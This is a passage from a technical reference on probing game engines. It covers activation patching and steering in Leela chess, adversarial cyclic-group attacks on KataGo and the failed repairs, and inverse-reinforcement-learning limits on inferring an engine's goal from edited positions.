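Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square, which allows a technique called activation patching. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original and edited boards, then ran it on the original again, this time replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the edited board. If the network's preference for the solution falls sharply, that square's original activations held important information at that layer.

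In the early layers, patching the edited square had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in this puzzle), although that move was two half-moves away. In the last layers, it came from patching g6, where the immediate move lands. Across all the puzzles, patching the second move's square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55.

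Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that copies information between squares, that often passes information from the future square back to the square of the first move. Blocking this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe they designed with the same structure as this head identified the future square 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a network with random settings. The future move can therefore be read from the network's activity, and the patching shows that the network's choice depends on that part of its activity.

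These results come from puzzles selected because they probably require looking ahead. The effects were weaker in the 17 per cent of puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The study followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

### When the network finds a move and drops it

A network can work out the right move and still not play it. To find such cases, Sandmann and colleagues read a move from each layer of the same Leela network by switching off the later layers. They found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer preferred the solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still working in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the future move with up to 79 per cent accuracy.

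To see what the layers favoured, they measured which concepts each layer's preferred moves increase:

preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, c is one of Stockfish 8's scores, such as king safety, and the sum runs over all legal moves. A positive result means the layer tends to give higher probability to moves that raise the score. Early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

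This measure compares positions before and after legal moves, so it shares a limitation with edited pairs. A move that makes the king safer may be popular for some other reason. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered the network, changing its activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The share of ordinary puzzles solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, and the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 dropped solutions. Steering in random directions had much less effect. The steering also made the network fail some puzzles it had solved before, so the caution is not simply an error.

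In 97.0 per cent of the dropped solutions, the network had represented the solution, and its value network rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. A tester can therefore get one answer from an edited pair's evaluations and another from its move probabilities.

### Features without a list of concepts

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the processing of a newer Leela network into thousands of simple features without choosing any concepts beforehand. They then looked for a chess rule to describe a feature and counted how often the rule fitted. One feature marks enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. Its rule held on 97.0 per cent of the squares where the feature was active, and the feature was active on 86.6 per cent of the squares where the rule held. For a feature that marks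 the enemy queen's mating threats, the figures were much lower, at 67.0 and 10.0 per cent. People still have to supply the rules, so this step depends on human concepts.

Lin and colleagues use these features to study a position where White has mate in one, but the network gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a safer capture. They trace this preference to features that give too much weight to defence around White's pawn on g2. Editing the position to remove the need for this defence, with a control edit elsewhere, would test their explanation using only the network's inputs and outputs.

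Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, combined board edits with changes inside Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Litman switched off its 128 attention heads one at a time and measured the average depth of the heads that affect a move. Raising the rating setting from 700 to 2500 increased this depth by 0.86 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once.

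Litman used edits to separate the two attacks, moving pieces so that the same knight move attacked only the king or only the queen. The increase was 0.40 for the king alone and 0.34 for the queen alone. These add up to 0.74, less than the 0.86 for the double attack, which suggests that the network does more than process each attack separately. The gap is probably larger than this, because even the network's best alternative to the double attack shifted by 0.29, and adding the two figures counts this general shift twice. Maia-3 predicts what people would play, so these figures don't measure how good the double attack is.

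### Choosing a method

Edits are the natural place to start because they work on any engine that accepts a position. If an edit has no more effect than its control, there may be nothing to look for inside the network. Probes are useful when the question is about a concept that can't be tied to a single piece. Patching is worth the extra computation once an edit has a clear effect and the tester wants to know how the network produces it. For a network of Leela's size, patching every square at all 15 layers takes 960 runs for each edited pair.

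| Method | Access needed | Cost | Dependence on human concepts | Causal strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pair with control | Evaluations or moves | Low: seconds per pair, dozens of pairs | Low for single pieces, higher for broad themes | Strong for the board change, weak for how the network processes it | Side effects of the edit; boards unlike those in training |
| Concept probe | Activations | Moderate: often tens of thousands of labelled positions | High | None on its own | Reads a related property, or misses one stored in a complex form |
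| Directions from preferred and rejected lines | Activations, search records and earlier versions of the network | High: filtering, retraining and expert time | Low when searching, higher when interpreting | Weak until someone changes the activity | Directions that fit a few positions and mean little |
| Patching from an edited board | Activations that the tester can overwrite | Moderate: up to hundreds of runs per pair | Low to moderate | Strong for where the information matters | Depends on the edit; mixes activity from two boards |
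| Steering or switching off parts | Activations that the tester can change | Moderate | High if the direction comes from a named concept | Strong for the part changed, weaker for the concept | Puts the network in an unnatural state |
| Retraining without a concept | Training data and code | Very high | High | Strong for the effect of the missing positions | Also removes other lessons from those positions |

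## What the exploits against Go engines show

Edits and probes both start from a position or concept that someone has chosen to examine. Researchers found KataGo's best-known flaw differently, by training a program to beat it. They used edited pairs only afterwards, to work out what KataGo was evaluating incorrectly.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

An adversarial policy, or adversary, is an agent trained to beat one opponent by exploiting its mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained two adversaries against KataGo. Each started with random weights and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, not against itself. Its tree search used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's policy network to predict the replies. Both adversaries trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger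 ones, all without search. Only the second then trained against versions that searched. The researchers needed to query KataGo but did not need access to its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary left stones inside areas that KataGo had surrounded. People would usually treat such stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo trained with, every stone still on the board counts, and an empty area that touches both colours belongs to nobody. When KataGo passed without capturing the stones, the adversary passed too, which ended the game, and won because it had one small corner to itself.

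Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the patched KataGo, exposed a more serious flaw. It leads KataGo to build a cyclic group, a large group that closes into a loop, around a few of the adversary's stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside, and KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late. A person would capture the stones inside the loop, which have few liberties and can't escape.

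The cyclic attack also works against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games and has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 58 to 84 per cent, so the drop from 82 per cent may be chance.

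The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in over 2,300 games on a public server it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. It therefore can't have beaten KataGo by becoming better at Go in general.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Others have since used the attack to beat several more top Go programs, including FineArt, so the flaw is not limited to one network or one sequence of moves.

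### Confident until the capture

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group in one corner that looked dead. At move 74, it began using those stones to surround the loop of KataGo stones around them. KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move at any time until move 189. After that the loop was lost, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

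KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth several times first. The adversary's own estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

More search helps less than one might expect, probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the loop as safe in all of them, a defensive move looks like a wasted turn. The search detects the danger only when one of its lines reaches the capture. Successful traps were also deeper against versions of KataGo that searched more. The decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against versions that searched less.

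Wang and colleagues tested how much more search would help KataGo. They took five games that it had lost at a million visits per move, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. In eight of another ten positions, half a million visits were enough to find a winning move.

If the referee used to check edits had been KataGo itself with far more search, it would have confirmed KataGo's evaluation in those five positions, even though a beginner could see the problem. For positions like these, the referee has to be a person or a program that evaluates groups differently.

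### Breaking the loop with one stone

An adversary's wins show that something is wrong with KataGo, but they don't show that the loop is the cause, because the games contain hundreds of moves and other odd features. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues isolated the loop with edited pairs, the closest published example of the method this reference describes. They made the smallest change they could in each pair, recolouring one stone or two adjacent stones, or moving one stone to the next point.

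| Source of the position | What the edit does | State of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few moves available | Breaks the loop | Dead on both boards |
| A game between one of the researchers and KataGo | Breaks the loop | Dead on both boards |
| Adapted from a game against the adversary | Leaves the loop open | Alive on both boards |
| The same game, with the loop already broken | Nothing relevant (control edit) | No loop on either board |

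The edits to the loop don't change which groups are alive or dead, how many liberties they have, or which next moves are best. The score also stays the same, except in the position from the researcher's game, where it may change by one point without affecting who wins. Even so, many versions of KataGo's network, used without search, evaluated the two boards very differently in both pairs with a dead group.

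Most edited pairs are hard to interpret because the tester doesn't know how much the edit changed the true value of the position. Here people can see that the edit hardly changed it, so nearly all of the difference between KataGo's evaluations of the two positions must be KataGo's error.

#### Two channels in layer 26

Wang and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity on the two boards of each pair. A layer of this network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, most channels were similar on both boards, but two or three differed across the entire board. The paper labels the two clearest ones M4 and K15.

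The same two channels stood out in the hand-built position and in the position from the researcher's game. They also differed, though less, in the pair where the group was alive. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the group there is safe with or without the loop. Neither channel stood out in the control pair, so they don't respond to every small change in that part of the board.

In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the board fixed and compared the original network with a later one that had trained on cyclic groups. The largest differences in layer 26 were in the same channels, so breaking the loop and retraining affect the network in a similar way.

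They warn that these channels may not be the cause of the mistake. The most heavily retrained of the nine versions of the network they examined began to differ clearly from the rest around layer 16, and the gap widened sharply around layers 21 and 22. The error may therefore arise earlier and become most visible in layer 26. Activation patching, described in the previous section, could test this. A researcher would copy M4 and K15 from the board with the broken loop into the network while it evaluates the complete loop. If the evaluation then matched that of the broken loop, the mistake would have to pass through those two channels.

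The sample is also very small, with three pairs and one control. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network may still classify a loop with one stone missing as a loop. The third pair suggests that the network can distinguish the two at least some of the time, since leaving the loop open changed the two channels. A tester could create more pairs by opening the same loop at a different stone each time, then check whether KataGo corrects its evaluation in every case.

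#### Why a loop might mislead the network

David Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. If the group forms a loop, the information would travel all the way round without the network detecting that it had returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. KataGo already receives liberty counts in its input, so the error would have to arise later, when the network predicts whether the group will survive.

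Four edited boards could test this idea. Two have a complete loop, one with many liberties and one with few. The other two have the same groups with the loop broken. The quantity of interest is

I = [V(loop, many) − V(loop, few)] − [V(broken, many) − V(broken, few)]

where V is the evaluation for the owner of the group. If the network counts liberties repeatedly, taking some away should matter less when the loop is complete, and I should be negative. If I is close to zero, the loop raises the evaluation by about the same amount whatever the number of liberties, which would count against Wu's explanation.

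### Repairing KataGo with contrasting positions

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on cyclic groups by starting about one in 1,250 of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. Wu chose these positions by hand and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same group had a different number of liberties, or a different number of eyes that looked false but were real. These examples are edited pairs used for training. A network can evaluate both boards in a pair correctly only if its evaluation depends on the changed feature.

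The repair worked well against the adversary it was meant to stop. That adversary had won every game against the original network without search. Against a network with five months of the new training, it won 5.9 per cent of games, and at 32 visits it won none of 50.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, using about half the computing power of its original training. It won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 7 out of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured cyclic groups, but in the example they show, the loop had moved from a corner to the middle of one side.

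The retrained adversary also became worse at beating the old KataGo, winning 56 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, down from 97.3 per cent. The old and new networks therefore fail on somewhat different loops. KataGo seems to have learned to handle loops like those in its new examples without fully learning to handle loops in general.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They examined KataGo's own networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on cyclic positions for over twice as long. They also repaired a network themselves over nine rounds. In each round they trained the network against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the repaired network. The third defence was a new network built on a transformer.

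They trained new adversaries against each of these networks. The last column of the table compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including the training of any earlier adversary it was based on, with the power used to train the network.

| Defended network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift (not cyclic) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
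| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large cyclic group | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
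| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All three defences made attacks harder but failed against a newly trained adversary. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The repair also weakened the network at ordinary Go. After nine rounds, it lost 66 per cent of its games to the network it had started from.

Stopping a known attack took far less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took the equivalent of 282 days on one graphics processor, and training the attackers took 5,114. If researchers could find new attacks with less computation, a network could train against many more kinds, and Tseng and colleagues think this might eventually lead to a complete defence. Amateur players can defend against every attack in the table without such training, usually by capturing the stones inside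 the loop, and someone who has learned to beat one cyclic attack can almost certainly beat the others.

The transformer was meant to test whether convolutions explain the flaw. Earlier Go networks use convolutions to combine information from neighbouring points and spread it across the board layer by layer, which could plausibly cause trouble with a large loop. A transformer can connect distant points directly, but it still lost to a cyclic attack, so convolutions can't be the whole explanation. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

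Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead. A KataGo developer gives a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary. Cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too few examples to learn from. They also come in a huge number of varieties, which differ in the size of the loop, its eyes and liberties, and whether the group inside is alive. An adversary tends to find one or two varieties that work and then stops exploring, so each attack reveals only a small part of the problem.

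### A change that KataGo ignores

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and plays as if it could then capture one back. Recapturing would repeat an earlier board position. Some versions of Go's "superko" rule forbid this, while others forbid it only if the same player is also to move. Under the stricter version, KataGo can't recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

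The developer changed the superko rule in these positions. Like a change of komi, this edit leaves every stone where it is. The true result flips, but the network's predictions stay the same. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, and the developer's best guess is that the network has learned to ignore it.

This is the reverse of what happens with the loop:

| Edit | True result | KataGo's network |
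|---|---|---|
| Breaking the loop around a dead group | Stays the same | Changes its evaluation sharply |
| Changing the superko rule in a gift position | Flips | Keeps its evaluation |

A tester who looked only for large effects would miss the superko error. But more search fixes it fairly easily, because the whole mistake happens within two or three moves.

### KataGo in 2026

About a month after Shin Jin-seo's victory in July 2026, Nate Morse told Lantz that the obvious versions of the cyclic attack no longer work against KataGo. Shin didn't use them. Morse believes that KataGo still misjudges many other kinds of position, and that most are harder for people to understand than a ring of stones.

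A fixed adversarial attack beats only the current version of KataGo, because its developers can then train it on those positions and get a stronger program. Morse doesn't find adversarial attacks very interesting for this reason, but adversaries can be retrained too. The KataGo networks from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 had all trained on cyclic positions, and retrained adversaries still won 47, 65 and 75 per cent of games against them, respectively, at 4,096 visits. The increase doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse, since the adversaries also differed. The results suggest that blocking the attacks people know how to play by hand is much easier than removing the weakness.

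The May 2024 network is the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and KataGo has changed a great deal since. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, credits the transformer networks KataGo adopted in 2026 with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer is only a rough guide to the new networks because it had far less training than KataGo, and they leave open whether a much deeper one would solve the problem. Large groups in general also remain a problem. A description of a small 2025 network on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page says that Go networks are already weak when there are very large groups or capturing races, where two groups compete to capture each other first.

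A player who tries the original ring attack on today's KataGo will therefore probably lose. A newly trained adversary might also lose, but the record so far gives little reason to assume it would.

KataGo also has a newer option that can help users work around a blind spot. The KataGo release notes entry *Experimental Eval Cache, Bugfixes* describes a cache that stores what the search has found. If a user follows a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, then steps back, KataGo is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position. The option is off by default, and testers should leave it off when they compare edited boards, because otherwise the evaluation of one board could depend on which others they had looked at first.

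### Misjudging a position and valuing a feature

Suppose a tester who has never heard of the cyclic attack finds that KataGo rates Black 40 points ahead with a complete loop and 20 points behind with a broken one. The difference is far larger than noise, and a suitable control edit has no effect. The tester would naturally conclude that KataGo values loops.

In one sense it does, because the loop carries a lot of weight in the evaluation. But the evaluation is a prediction about the game, and this prediction is wrong. Let T be the true value of a position and e the engine's error, so that V = T + e. The measured difference is then

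Δ = [T(x′) − T(x)] + [e(x′) − e(x)]

The first bracket is the real change the edit made, and the second is the change in the engine's error. Breaking the loop barely changes T, so nearly all of Δ comes from the error. Changing the superko rule produces a large change in T and an opposite change in e, which cancel out.

The error caused by the loop is probably much the same in every rotation, and it is present on only one of the two edited boards, so neither a noise floor nor a control edit can separate the brackets.

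Several further tests can help to show whether a large Δ reflects a mistaken prediction:

- Play on from both boards until the fate of the group is settled. In the adversary's games, KataGo's evaluation collapsed around the time of the capture. It had rated its position highly because it expected the group to live.
- Compare KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. If it gives the group's area to Black with the loop and to White without it, Δ comes from a prediction about life and death, which a person can often check.
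- Add a loop to a group that is certain to live either way. If the evaluation stays the same, the loop matters only because it affects KataGo's estimate of the group's safety.

These tests are easy to interpret for a ring of stones, because beginners can tell the group is dead. They are much harder to interpret where KataGo's judgement is better than ours. If, as Morse expects, KataGo misjudges a kind of position that no person understands, a tester may have no way to know whether a large Δ shows something useful about Go or is a mistake by KataGo.

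### Ordinary positions say little about rare ones

KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and many professionals studied with it. Yet to Wang and colleagues' knowledge, nobody had exploited either of these flaws before. The explanation is partly statistical. If a tester checks n randomly chosen positions and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 positions without an error, the rate could still be one in 1,000. If a surrounded loop appeared in only one of every 100,000 ordinary positions, an invented but plausible rate, a test of 3,000 would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

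An average error rate that low would hardly matter in games between people who aren't looking for loops, but it doesn't protect an engine against an opponent who creates them on purpose. In every lost game that Wang and colleagues examined, the adversary still set up a loop, or a loop missing one stone. The inconsistencies in chess engines described earlier also became more extreme when a program searched for them.

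For the same reason, the exploits should be less of a concern to someone who edits ordinary positions. The cyclic flaw doesn't suggest that KataGo misjudges a common corner sequence or a cut in the centre, since its training games include many examples of these. The tester should be more careful if either board contains a loop, a very large group in a capturing race, or a repetition that depends on the superko rule. An edit can also complete a loop by accident, since recolouring one stone was enough in Wang and colleagues' pairs.

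### Finding a flaw and explaining it

Wang and colleagues discovered the cyclic flaw by training an adversary rather than by editing positions, and only then knew which stone to change. Before that, a tester would have had to start from a position with an almost complete loop, suspect that the loop mattered, and know that completing it would not change the group's fate. Trying every possible edit on ordinary boards would rarely have completed a loop while leaving the group's fate unchanged.

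A person can sometimes find a weakness without an adversary. Michael Dennis, another member of the team, built a board in which Black has several separate groups and can always win by reconnecting them whenever White threatens to split them. KataGo, playing both sides, lost this position as Black 40 per cent of the time. The board helped inspire the project, but it is unlike anything that happens in a real game, so it shows that KataGo can fail without showing that an opponent could bring about such a failure. The adversary's wins do show this, because it has to reach its positions by legal moves against KataGo's replies. The attacks described earlier that add meaningless stones to a board don't have to reach their positions through play either.

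One reply to this criticism is that edits were never meant to search for flaws. Training the cyclic adversary took over 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, and it produced a program that wins but no explanation of why. Partway through its training, the adversary was beating KataGo's network without search by attacking large groups while leaving many of its own stones open to capture. Some of the large groups were loops, but most were not. It would be hard to tell from the games alone whether the loops, the size of the groups or the loose stones had caused KataGo's mistakes. An edit can change one of these features and leave the others in place, and comparing the original and edited positions takes two evaluations.

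## What evaluations reveal about an agent's goal

Leela's makers chose winning as its objective, so nobody needs an edited position to discover that. If removing a knight lowers Leela's evaluation by ten percentage points, the tester learns how much that knight improves the chance of winning, by the network's estimate. This is a belief about chess, and most edits to chess and Go positions reveal beliefs of this kind.

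Such beliefs can differ widely between agents with the same objective. AlphaZero's objective was to win, both in ordinary chess and in the variant where pawns can move sideways, but the fitted piece values made a queen worth far fewer pawns in the variant. A tester who doesn't know the objective has to infer it from moves and evaluations, and many objectives can produce the same moves.

### Many goals fit the same moves

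Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns numbers to what happens, and trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, found that behaviour in a single environment cannot settle the answer. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy π, which specifies an action for every state, is optimal for the reward R exactly when

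(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a holds the corresponding probabilities for action *a*. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state, so the inequality means no other action leads to better states on average.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because an agent with nothing to gain has no reason to prefer any action. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which actions are best. Amin and Singh regard these last two ambiguities as harmless.

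The serious ambiguity is between goals that lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that is on the way. The two goals lead to different behaviour only after someone moves the walls.

### Rewarding material without changing a move

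Some changes to a reward function never affect the best move. One such change, potential-based shaping, assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives the agent an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. These extra rewards cancel over a whole game.

Suppose a chess agent gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with γ set to 1. Let Φ be 0.1 for each pawn of material lead, and zero once the game is over. Starting from equal material, three games give these rewards:

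| Game | When the queen falls | At the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a queen, then the game | +0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 |
| Gives up its queen, then wins | −0.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 |
| Wins a queen, then loses | +0.9 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0 |

The totals equal the results of the games, so this agent should choose the same moves as one rewarded only for winning, and no edit to a board position could distinguish the two by their moves.

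Their evaluations can differ, however, if an evaluation is a forecast of the reward still to come. Suppose an agent is a knight ahead and has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which drops to 50 per cent without the knight. If the agent is rewarded only at the end, removing the knight lowers its evaluation from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent rewarded for material has already received 0.3 for the knight, so its evaluation is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 before the edit and 0.5 after it. A tester who used Δ to measure what an agent cares about would conclude that the agent rewarded for material doesn't care about knights.

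The recommended-move check described earlier could reveal the difference, because the evaluation given by the agent rewarded for material would fall by 0.9 whenever it captured a queen without losing anything in return. Leela's training uses only the final result, so its evaluations don't have this problem.

### Separating goals from mistakes

So far the agent has been assumed to pursue its goal perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

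p(R) = π

An observer sees only the engine's policy, π. For any reward function, some planner produces π, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Observed behaviour therefore can't distinguish an engine that aims to win and plans well from one that aims to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't help identify its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one in which the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length. Part of this argument is informal, because the lengths depend on the programming language.

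Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help either, because the reversed explanation fits its behaviour in all of them. Inferring its goal therefore requires an assumption about how it plans that doesn't come from the observations. Anyone who calls KataGo's losses in cyclic positions mistakes is already assuming that it was trying to win.

That assumption is easy to justify for a Go engine. KataGo's search favours moves with high estimated utility, and its code is public, so researchers can read the planner directly instead of inferring it from the moves. The argument is stronger against a network that chooses moves without search, because planning and any goal are mixed together in its learned weights.

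### Choosing the environment

If the agent acts optimally, Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments needs surprisingly few of them. In their most favourable setting, the observer can decide how every action moves the agent between states. The procedure has two stages:

1. Give the agent direct choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state. Find the least rewarding state in the same way.
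2. For each other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble, with probability α of ending in the worst state and 1 − α of ending in the best. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst (0) to best (1).

The second stage can test all the states in parallel. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 27 environments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven for the gambles. The number of environments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision.

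Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many set-ups they tried. In the earlier example with squares x and y, adding walls showed that the agent preferred y when y was at most four steps away and x was at least eleven.

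The result assumes a perfect planner, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. It also avoids shaping by attaching rewards to states. A shaping reward depends on the change from one state to the next. If rewards may depend on that change, shaping leaves the best moves the same under any rules with the same discount factor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. Observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover its reward up to a constant. The choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where a reward learned in the first works in both, but learning in the second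 leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that researchers ran into this problem in practice when they tried to reuse a recovered reward in a new environment.

Editing a position lets the tester decide which choice the engine faces. This helps because nobody has an engine's complete policy, and ordinary games rarely reach the most informative positions. But editing pieces can't reduce the ambiguity about the engine's goal below what Ng and Russell's theorem allows. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's action in every state, and a board with one knight missing is just another state of the same game. Changing komi or the superko rule is closer to the chosen environments Amin and Singh have in mind, because it changes how the game works.

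*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming the agent acts on an internal model of the world.

### A test with a known answer

KataGo offers a way to check whether edits can recover a goal, because its goal has a second, documented part. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the utility that the search maximises as the sum of a term for winning and a term for score:

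u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin in points, sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and c sets the weight of the score. Wu lowered c from 0.5 to 0.4 early in training. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score its network predicts. The arctan curve is steepest at x₀, so the search favours likely small gains over unlikely large ones.

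KataGo's sample settings file gives the score a static weight of 0.10 and a dynamic weight of 0.30, and moves the centre of the dynamic part 20 per cent of the way towards zero. In the forum thread about KataGo's points (spook and colleagues), Wu adds that this formula uses the expected self-play score, not the lead shown to users.

Comparing an engine's evaluations before and after an edit that keeps the same winner but increases the margin probably wouldn't reveal the score term. If Black is certain to win by 10 points on one board and by 30 on the other, x₀ is 10 in one search and 30 in the other, so Wu's formula gives both boards a utility of 1. The displayed win rate wouldn't reveal the score term either, because it leaves the term out.

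An example in KataGo's documentation shows the effect. The table breaks down the utility of each of two moves from the same search, assuming the default weight for winning.

| Move | Win rate | Lead | Utility | Part from winning | Part from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 86.7% | 8.2 points | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.018 |
| D4 | 93.7% | 12.3 points | 0.929 | 0.873 | 0.056 |

Black leads by about eight points, but the score adds only 0.018 of a possible 0.4 to the utility of Q5. It adds three times as much to the utility of D4, which has a larger expected winning margin. The figures for D4 come from only two visits, but they illustrate why the test should compare two moves in one search, where x₀ is the same for both.

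Nobody appears to have published such a test. It could work like this:

1. Take Go endgames for which an exact solver gives the score after each move, such as those Husna and Müller used. Choose positions where White's best move wins and another move loses by a few points. Both a desire to win and a desire for points favour the best move here.
2. Change komi by 20 points in White's favour. Now both moves win, and only the score gives KataGo a reason to prefer the better one.
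3. Limit the search to these two moves, which KataGo's analysis engine allows, and record its choice on the original and edited boards.
4. Repeat the test with both score weights set to zero. Turn off the default half-point bonus for tidy endgame play throughout.

KataGo should choose the larger margin on nearly all the edited boards with its normal settings, and clearly less often with the score weights set to zero. The zero-weight run is essential because the network learned from games played with the score term, so its policy network may favour larger margins even when the search no longer rewards them.

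A stricter version would hide the settings from the tester. For each of 20 batches of positions, a colleague would toss a coin to decide whether the score weights are normal or zero, and the tester would have to identify the setting from KataGo's moves. At least 15 correct answers would count as success, since a tester who guessed would get that many only 2 per cent of the time.

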